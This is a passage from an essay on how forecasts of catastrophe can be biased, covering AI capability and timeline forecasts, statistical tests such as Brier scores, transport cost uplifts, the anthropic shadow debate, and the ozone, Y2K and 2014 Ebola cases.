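The tournament and the trial suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and overestimate how readily those improvements lead to harm. If so, a forecast of AI catastrophe could contain two large errors that partly cancel. But the evidence is one cluster of surprising test scores and one trial, and the two sets of forecasts differ in kind. The tournament's participants made predictions about AI models that did not yet exist, up to three years ahead. The trial's forecasters were predicting what existing models would do within weeks, so they had little chance to misjudge the speed of progress.

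One result in Epoch AI's survey points the other way. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" during 2025 for models helping someone make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help, as had an earlier panel on AI and biological risk. But a company's rating is a judgement about what a model could do, whereas Hong and colleagues counted what novices did. The two groups of forecasters could therefore have erred in opposite directions, as the results suggest.

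In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the top global risk for the next two years, largely because AI had made convincing deepfakes so easy to produce before a year of major elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) later found that half of the known cases they examined from around the world were not meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These findings only weakly support the idea that people overestimate harm, because the report ranked risks without giving probabilities for particular outcomes, the 78 cases exclude deepfakes that nobody detected, and it is very hard to measure whether a fake changed anyone's vote.

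Authorities also reacted. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received an automated phone call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission declared that existing law banned AI-generated voices in such calls. The ruling may have deterred imitators, but it can't explain why so few deepfakes in other countries did much damage.

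Software flaws fit the pattern less well than they first seem to. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, an increase that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. The steady share doesn't show that the leap in capability caused no extra harm. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the damage, since they range from trivial ones to ones that can shut down a hospital.

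The FBI's figure for losses from cybercrime in 2026, once published, will be a better test of forecasts than a count of flaws. Losses in 2025 were nearly $21 billion. The median expert on the institute's panel expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly.

Forecasters don't overestimate every real-world effect of AI. The clearest exception is revenue, which they underestimated by half. The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, which is that a model can quickly become useful to people who pay for it and check its work, but a novice at a laboratory bench has to get every step right without knowing which advice is wrong.

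None of this is strong evidence about sleepwalk bias, because nobody in the trial was trying to stop the participants. The forecasters overestimated the hazard, and correcting for institutional response would not have fixed that.

### Changes of mind

Many forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. These revisions can be informative even before the outcome is known. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would make it now. When revisions keep going the same way, the earlier forecasts were probably biased.

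*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The gap between the two dates is odd for such similar ideas, and is a reason not to take either date too literally. The forecasters all read the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked in isolation. Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few forecasts in the field have resolved to check anyone's calibration.

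The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they thought 75% was more accurate. On this evidence, they had predicted faster progress than occurred, unlike almost all other forecasters.

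In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed little in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), but shortened sharply in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029.

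The main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4%. However, METR's estimate covers only one company and is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

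*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several others who changed their minds at about the same time, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also lists many sceptics who did not change their minds. The experts on the institute's panel were much more cautious in the spring. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, though they were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that it existed, which is a stricter test.

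A forecaster can predict a technology well and still be wrong about how people react to it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's attempt to describe the coming years of AI. The technical predictions, such as chatbots turning into agents, held up well, but most of the predictions about politics and culture did not. This is one essay by one person, but a forecaster has to get politics and culture right to predict how institutions will respond.

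The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask its panel directly about harm from AI and the response to it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would, by 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The median expert also gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Some experts said they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first, so their estimates already include some response.

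The following round, on AI's benefits, suggests that the experts also see a gap between what AI can do and what changes as a result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they expected rapid progress to cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to 500,000 a year by 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress is slow. But many doubted that new treatments would be the main cause of the decline in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high.

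The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its newest models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

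## Measuring bias when catastrophes are rare

Researchers could tell from the laboratory trial that forecasters had expected too much of AI, because the trial had 153 participants and ended after eight weeks. They can't run repeated trials of a pandemic. A forecast of catastrophe usually gives a low probability to a single event years away, and if the date passes without a disaster, that outcome is compatible with almost any forecast.

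### Adding up the probabilities

The simplest test for bias is to add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. If someone gives ten disasters a 30% chance each, about three should happen. If none do, the forecasts were probably too high.

The average ten-year risks that Lugar's experts gave for the four kinds of attack add up to 1.3 expected attacks (0.292 + 0.326 + 0.305 + 0.398), and none happened as Lugar had worded the questions. But if the four forecasts were correct and independent, the chance of no attacks was

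0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 = 0.20

So if the forecasts were accurate, there was a one in five chance that none of the four kinds of attack would happen. If the four kinds tend to happen together or not at all, the chance is higher, up to 60%.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

B = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they really believe, not by exaggerating it.

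Lugar's experts score 0.11 if none of the attacks happened and 0.21 if Ghouta counts as the chemical attack. A calmer forecaster who gave each of the four attacks a 10% chance would have scored 0.01 without Ghouta and 0.21 with it. Whether that forecaster easily beats the experts or ties with them therefore depends on how "terrorist" is defined.

Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so the Brier score can't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. To measure bias, a researcher needs to subtract the observed frequency from the average forecast, as Bickel and Kim did for rain forecasts. The average forecast from Lugar's experts was 33 percentage points too high if Ghouta isn't counted and 8 points too high if it is.

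The Brier score is also insensitive to errors about rare events. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% is off by a factor of three, but on average she scores only 0.0004 worse than someone who says 1%.

Questions that ask "how many" are more informative than yes-or-no questions, because the answers show how far off a forecast was. On average, Lugar's experts expected 7.5 new nuclear states within twenty years, and there was at most one. If countries acquire the bomb independently of one another, the chance of seeing one or none when the expected number is *m* is *e*^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*). For 7.5 expected states, that is about 0.5%. Using the experts' median of six, which a few very high answers can't distort, it is 1.7%. This one count is therefore stronger evidence of pessimism than all four forecasts of attacks. (The formula overstates the case somewhat, because new nuclear states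 may come in clusters with long gaps between them.)

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a reader suspects that the true risk is only a third of what forecasters state. Each time a disaster with a stated probability of *p* fails to happen, the evidence shifts towards this suspicion by a factor of

(1 − *p*/3) / (1 − *p*)

For a forecast of 10%, the factor is 0.967/0.9, or 1.074. One such result is very weak evidence, but the factors for independent results multiply, so 32 of them give a combined factor of about ten. The table shows how many forecasts are needed to favour the suspicion by ten to one if no disaster happens.

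| Stated probability | True risk if the suspicion is right | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 32 |
| 1% | 0.33% | 343 |
| 0.1% | 0.033% | 3,450 |

The stated probabilities in every row add up to roughly three expected disasters, but Lugar's add up to only 1.3. None of the disasters in his forecasts happened, which favours the suspicion of bias by about three to one, so someone who already thought the experts were probably right could reasonably still think so.

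The numbers in the table are also minimums, because they assume that no disaster occurs. Even if the true risk is 3.3%, 32 forecasts have only about a one-in-three chance of passing without a disaster. A single disaster would raise the number of forecasts needed from 32 to about 49. For a forecaster who gives nuclear war a 1% chance every year, the test would take 343 years without a nuclear war.

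Forecasts about the same danger provide less evidence than independent forecasts would. Eighty-five people answered Lugar's survey, but their answers could be compared with only four outcomes. Forecasts on different questions can also depend on the same event. Suppose 32 forecasts of 10% each describe a different attack by one terrorist group, and every attack requires the group to obtain a certain virus. If it doesn't, none of the attacks will happen, and the 32 forecasts together will shift the evidence by a factor of little more than the 1.074 that a single forecast would provide.

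A rough formula for the number of independent forecasts that *n* related ones are worth is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

where *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 32 forecasts are worth about eight, and no number of additional forecasts can bring the total above ten.

### Directional bias in AI forecasters

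Measuring bias is much easier when there are hundreds of outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three older AI models. The answers were already known, so Spiro could calculate each model's average error immediately. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, Claude Sonnet by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14. If the questions were independent, chance would typically move such an average by less than 2 points, too little to explain these errors.

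The answers to old questions may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.25, little or no better than answering 50% every time. The human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.10.

Many of the questions were about welcome or neutral events, so the lean towards yes was not pessimism. It also varied by subject. In a smaller set of questions that Spiro sorted by subject, the models' forecasts were on average 25 points too high for technology but only about 8 for economics. The human forecasters were also 25 points too high on technology before the launch of ChatGPT, but 8 points too low afterwards. This apparent overcorrection could easily be chance, because there were only 16 technology questions before the launch and eight after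 it.

The same model can lean in opposite directions on different sets of questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o leaned strongly towards no when predicting scientific results. It was right on 19% of the original questions and 77% of altered versions, which suggests it mostly answered no to both. GPT-5.4 leaned slightly towards yes. After a correction for these leanings, none of the six models tested was more than two points better than chance.

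*OptimismBench* (2026) compared optimistic and pessimistic bias directly and found that 14 of 16 models were too optimistic, while the other two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic. The choice of model explained 35% of the variation in bias, and the subject area only 4%. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated how often such events happen, but the models were then just repeating the stated rate, and there is no such rate to provide for an unprecedented catastrophe.

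Asking several models is also a weak safeguard, because their errors tend to be similar. The errors of Spiro's three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, close to Spiro's own figure of 1.3. Correcting an AI forecast would require fresh measurements for the model in use and for similar questions. Forecasting systems have improved so much since GPT-4o that its 12-point figure is now mainly of historical interest.

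### Cost overruns

Planners of railways and roads underestimate costs so regularly that the British government requires a correction. The method, called reference class forecasting, starts from finished projects of the same kind. For each project, analysts remove inflation and any reserve for unexpected costs, then divide the actual cost by the estimate and subtract one to get the overrun. A railway estimated at £100 million that costs £130 million has an overrun of 30%. The analysts then rank the overruns and use the ranking to find how much to add to a new estimate, an amount called the uplift.

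The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) draws on 355 rail projects and 977 road projects from around the world.

| Project and stage of planning | Mean overrun | Median overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, early outline | 56% | 19% | 121% |
| Rail, full business case | 30% | 19% | 60% |
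| Road, early outline | 48% | 16% | 108% |
| Road, full business case | 22% | 16% | 47% |

For a railway with a full business case and an estimate of £100 million, the expected cost is £130 million, and a budget of £160 million has an 80% chance of being enough. More detailed planning doesn't change the median overrun, but it makes very large overruns less common.

The UK government's current Treasury guidance, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on the average error in past forecasts by their own organisation or similar bodies. As planners identify specific risks and pay to prevent them, they should reduce the adjustment in proportion, so that they don't count the same risk twice.

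Some evidence suggests that the method works. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that Britain beat its target for finishing projects within budget by 12%, while the United States, which did not use the method, fell short by 17%. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole gap. According to the UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, costs rose by an average of only 7% between stages of rail projects once planners had included uplifts and reserves.

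An uplift works whether planners are sincerely too optimistic or deliberately quote a low price to win approval. It requires only enough finished projects and a new project that resembles them. The transport analysts consider fewer than 20 projects too few. Britain had only 18 suitable rail projects, so they pooled these with foreign ones after checking that the overruns were similar. Lugar's four forecasts of attacks would be far too few by that standard. If an uplift is wrong, analysts will discover the mistake within a few years as more projects finish, whereas a wrong discount on forecasts of catastrophe could go unnoticed until the catastrophe.

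### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Observer selection is the distortion that arises because nobody is left to record the worst outcomes. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody could ever record that a forecast of it came true. Philosophers disagree about whether observer selection also makes humanity's long survival misleading as evidence of safety.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people can underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have wiped them out, because they can only observe a history they survived. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets like Earth. Over a million years, each has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, 450 have one that kills everybody, and 50 have one that leaves survivors. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants,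 only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their geological record. If the inhabitants take that frequency for the true risk, they underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the general factor is (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of risks that would certainly kill everyone. They think the problem affects estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares to the extent that these rely on Earth's record. Estimates based on astronomical observations of other stars are much more reliable.

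The argument also comes up in debates about particle accelerators. The physicist Piet Hut and Martin Rees, the astronomer who later made the bioterror bet, reasoned in 1983 that accelerators couldn't destroy the Earth, because more energetic cosmic rays had been striking it for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find ourselves on a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had already tried to avoid this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that if cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster struck. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

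*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the problem does not exist. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors would see if the true risk were 50%. A geologist has to infer the true risk from what she sees, allowing for the fact that a planet with a 50% risk would probably have lost its inhabitants long ago.

A numerical example shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose the record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption, which people survived. The table compares a planet where the risk of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, matching the observed frequency, with a planet where it is 1 in 2. On both planets, the chance of surviving an eruption is 10%.

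| Evidence | Probability if the risk is 1 in 11 | Probability if the risk is 1 in 2 | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | Lower risk, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% | Higher risk, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | Lower risk, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Thomas objects that they left out the first row. With both rows included, the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true risk, as it would be for coin flips.

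Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. Unlike a human, the Martian could have seen humanity die out, but if both know the same history, they have the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same estimate. How someone chose the sample matters much more. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from their survival. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on that diet and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence.

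Part of the dispute remains open because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. In the comments on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets. The inhabitants initially give a 50% chance that their planet is dangerous. After they survive, one standard rule lowers this to 38.5% and another to 35.7%, a small difference. Another commenter, Trammell, pointed out that survival is evidence of safety under both rules. It would be uninformative only under a rule that nobody seems to have defended.

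The dispute hardly matters for smaller disasters. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and people have a 99% chance of surviving it well enough to record it, the factor in the formula of Ćirković and colleagues falls from 5.5 to 1.005. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of one from the record is ordinary evidence about how often such pandemics happen.

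Thomas's argument also means that humanity's survival counts against people who were nearly certain of an apocalypse by a date that has passed, but it is much weaker evidence about low risks. Eighty years of nuclear weapons without extinction favour an annual extinction risk of 0.01% over one of 0.1% by only 1.07 to one. Both sides also model the risk as constant, which is reasonable for volcanoes but not for a technology that changes every few months.

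### Substitutes for outcomes

When outcomes are missing, researchers can score forecasts of precursors, which are events that should come before a disaster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using groups of precursors that are each closely linked to the long-range outcome but only weakly linked to one another, so that each adds information. But nobody can check the link to an outcome that hasn't happened. This problem mattered in the tournament on existential risk, where participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to how worried they were about 2100.

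Precursors can still help forecasters decide when to reconsider a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress in AI should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if more than half of AI research becomes substantially automated. Forecasters who state such a threshold in advance will find it harder to explain the result away later.

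Karger and colleagues also propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly assign people with good forecasting records to separate teams, and each team predicts another team's median answer. Each team can be scored on how well it did this within days, even if the question is about 2050. If members can't collude and expect the other team to work hard on the question, their best strategy is to work out what a careful forecaster would conclude.

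Reciprocal scoring can reduce careless scatter in forecasts, but it can't reveal a sleepwalk bias that the whole panel shares. If the panel's median estimate of a risk is 1% and one member has good reason to think it is 5%, she will still score best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues treat the method as a "silver standard" and want to test it on questions with real outcomes as well. On such questions, reciprocal scores have so far agreed closely with scores based on the outcomes.

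Near misses are often more common than disasters, so they provide more data. The chance of disaster is the frequency of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a disaster. Suppose a nuclear-armed country has a serious false alarm every five years on average, and one in 50 such alarms would lead to a launch. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4% a year. Historians can try to count the alarms, though governments keep some of them secret and a rise in the count may only reflect better reporting. The one-in-50 figure is a judgement, and if the true figure is one in 500, the risk is ten times lower.

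That judgement depends on what stopped the earlier alarms from turning into disasters. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss, as NASA's managers and Feynman did from the Shuttle's damaged O-rings. If officers caught a false alarm by following a well-rehearsed procedure, that is some reason for confidence in the procedure, but if they caught it only because one officer happened to doubt his screen, the next officer might not.

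## Finding out why a predicted disaster did not happen

A predicted disaster that did not happen teaches little unless someone finds out why, whether or not it came close. People who worked to prevent it will credit their work, and people who doubted the danger will say there was never much to prevent. Four kinds of evidence help to decide between these explanations.

A model can estimate what would have happened without the response. It deserves trust only if it has already passed tests against measurements that its builders did not use to build it. Otherwise it just repeats the original warning with more decimal places. (Nobody has such a model of which governments would have built nuclear weapons without treaties and alliances, which is one reason the slow spread of the bomb is so hard to explain.)

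Researchers can also compare places that acted with places that did not. If both fared equally well, the response probably mattered little, unless the places that did nothing benefited from work done elsewhere.

If a measure reduced harm, the decline should also start after the measure took effect, with a delay that fits how it works. If harm fell earlier, something else must have started the decline.

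Finally, historians can investigate whether the forecast prompted the response and whether the response averted the disaster. A forecast was self-defeating only if both are true, because a response can avert a disaster without having been prompted by the forecast.

### Ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards, break down and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and they later banned almost all of it.

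Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulates ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grows by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years through the same kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the power of summer sunlight to burn skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

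These figures are credible because, by 2009, scientists had measured the underlying chemical reactions in laboratories and observed their effects in the atmosphere, independently of the simulation. The model does have gaps. *It's official*, a review on all-geo.org, points out that the simulated sea temperatures don't respond to the extra CFCs, which are also strong greenhouse gases. Such gaps could shift the dates, but they are unlikely to mean that the change would have been harmless.

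A bigger reservation is that nobody in the simulated world reacts, even as the ozone over the tropics vanishes. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and the Antarctic hole would have alarmed governments in any case. Without the Protocol, they would probably have reached a later or weaker agreement. The simulation therefore shows the effect of all controls on CFCs, which is larger than the effect of the Protocol compared with the likely alternative.

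Comparing countries does not help here, because CFCs mix throughout the atmosphere, and a country that kept making them would have had much the same ozone layer as its neighbours. Timing is more useful, but only if the comparison allows for the right delay between the cuts and the recovery. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a rapid recovery of the ozone layer would have been evidence against the theory. An early effect should appear in the concentrations of CFCs, which had risen for decades and started to level off and fall in the 1990s, after the cuts began.

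It is also unusually clear that the forecast led to action. The treaty restricted by name the chemicals that Molina and Rowland had warned about, and it is hard to think of another reason why manufacturers around the world would have given up a profitable product so quickly. The response prevented the disaster, and the 1974 warning was a good part of the reason for the response. If anything, the warning was too mild, since it did not predict the ozone hole over Antarctica.

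Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did, and that he had been "pretty naive about the politics". He was right about the hazard but too pessimistic about the response, which is a clear case of sleepwalk bias, although this is only one scientist's recollection.

### The year 2000 computer fault

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) gives the most thorough sceptical account of Y2K in *The Y2K scare*. He cites estimates that up to $500 billion was spent worldwide, including 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia, and argues that most of it was wasted. Many forecasters had expected severe economic damage. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said afterwards that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody had done more than they had by early 1998.

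Quiggin's main evidence is a comparison of countries. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and months before the new year its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments partly carried out plans to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Very little went wrong in any of these countries.

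The same pattern appeared within countries. Many small American firms had not prepared, but few reported failures. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion explained that firms tend not to report faults they can fix quickly. Quiggin replies that this explanation implies small firms could safely have waited for something to break and then repaired it, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

Quiggin also argues from timing. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some faults should have shown up early. The consultants Gartner Group expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

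That is a good argument, but an estimate of zero is too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, so five or six in 2000 were still possible. Organisations had also been repairing their systems for years by then, which may partly explain the lack of failures in 1999.

In reply to the comparison of countries, defenders of the spending argue that the ones that did little depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that places with older equipment should have had more trouble, since the fault was worst in old programs.

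The other reply is that these countries used software and information that Americans had already paid to correct. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit the claim that every organisation had to check vast numbers of separate devices, and he asks why Australia didn't do the same as Italy. Both points are evidence that so much checking wasn't needed, but they don't show that the repairs were unnecessary. Once an American company had corrected its accounting software, an Italian firm could get the correction by installing the new version, without a Y2K programme of its own. The comparison with Italy therefore measures what extra local spending achieved, and may be a poor guide to what repairs achieved as a whole.

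By Quiggin's own account, Italy also worked on its critical systems, which is roughly what he thinks everyone should have done. His comparison is also open to the Senate committee's doubts about the foreign data, which were that forecasters had missed late repairs and governments had not reported faults.

Some defenders point to other benefits. Within a week of the new year, Rankin (2000) argued in *Rankin On Thursday* that the benefits had exceeded the costs. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury had suggested beforehand that the new equipment could raise productivity, but named a loss of confidence as the greatest immediate threat. Better computers may justify some of the money, but they don't show that the spending prevented a disaster.

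Testing a representative sample of unrepaired systems with their clocks set forward would settle the matter. The late tests of embedded chips came closest, but there seem to be no comparable tests of ordinary business software. Australia's 17-page official review did not try to weigh costs against benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin found in *Y2K* that almost nobody had changed their mind and that there was still hardly any serious research.

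Quiggin blames incentives. Managers who skipped repairs risked lawsuits if anything failed, whereas those who overspent could say that the lack of failures proved them right. Quiggin also had a position to defend, since he had written in 1999 that the Y2K bug might never cause trouble. His comparison makes it very likely that much of the spending was unnecessary, but nobody knows how much trouble the essential repairs prevented.

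### Ebola in 2014

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it, so isolating patients and burying the dead safely can stop an epidemic. West African countries had reported 3,685 cases by the end of August 2014. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015 without more intervention or changes in behaviour. Including unreported cases, their estimate was 1.4 million.

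The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 reported cases. The comparable projection is 550,000, because the 1.4 million includes unreported cases. Even the lower projection was 19 times the final count.

CDC's Ebola projection was a warning, and CDC presented it as one. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher figures would be very unlikely if governments carried out the measures already promised. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* reported that CDC's director was also optimistic that the worst case would not happen, but its headline said 1.4 million cases were "predicted".

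A warning can still be inaccurate. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projections with reported cases at the end of December, and a later CDC study did the same for Liberia at the end of October.

| Country and date | Projected without further action | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 31 October 2014 | 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December 2014 | 226,000 | 8,012 |
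| Sierra Leone, 27 December 2014 | 7,600 | 9,409 |

In Sierra Leone, more people fell ill than the model had projected for a country that took no further action, even though aid workers and the government had opened many new treatment beds. The response can't explain that error, because the projection was too low.

Liberia is harder to explain, because aid, changes in behaviour and faults in the model could all have contributed to the gap between forecast and outcome. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) reports that the country had two treatment units with 20 beds each in mid-July, and that they were turning patients away by the end of the month. In mid-August the charity Médecins Sans Frontières opened a unit with 120 beds. By late September there were more beds than new patients.

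Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, used CDC's model to estimate that Liberia would have had 2,244 more Ebola cases between 23 September and 31 October without the treatment units, 4,487 more without community care centres and similar settings, and 9,097 more without either. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects because each infection prevented also prevents the infections that would have followed from it. For the same reason, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the two measures.

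The 9,097 cases make up just over half of the gap between projection and outcome at the end of October, but aid does not account for all of them. The "similar settings" included communities where people avoided touching the sick and buried the dead safely. According to Nyenswah and colleagues, fewer than ten of the 80 or more planned care centres ever operated, so changes in behaviour must account for much of this category. No one counted the patients in the category. Washington and Meltzer arrived at 35% by adjusting the percentage until the model matched the reported cases, so the match can't confirm that the percentage was right.

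*The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* (Funk, Ciglenecki and colleagues, 2017) uses better data, from Lofa County in northern Liberia, where a treatment unit grew from ten beds to about 100. It estimates that the share of patients seeking care rose from 36% to 87% during the outbreak. Much of the increase seems to have come before the main health campaigns.

If the unit had kept to its official ten beds, the county would have had 4.7 times as many cases as it did. But staff had already squeezed in up to 40 patients, and with room for 40 there would have been only 1.4 times as many. If people had stayed as reluctant to seek care as they were at the start, there would have been 1.9 times as many. Beds and behaviour both seem to have helped, but the last figure has a 95% range from 1.0 to 109, so it isn't clear from the data which helped more.

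Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues estimate in *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* that the extra beds there prevented 56,600 cases by early February 2015. The figure could be as low as 29,200 or as high as 148,000, depending on what share of cases were reported. Their model also let transmission fall for other reasons, such as changes in behaviour, so the estimate does not include those reductions. They think this makes it conservative, because treatment centres probably also led to more safe burials.

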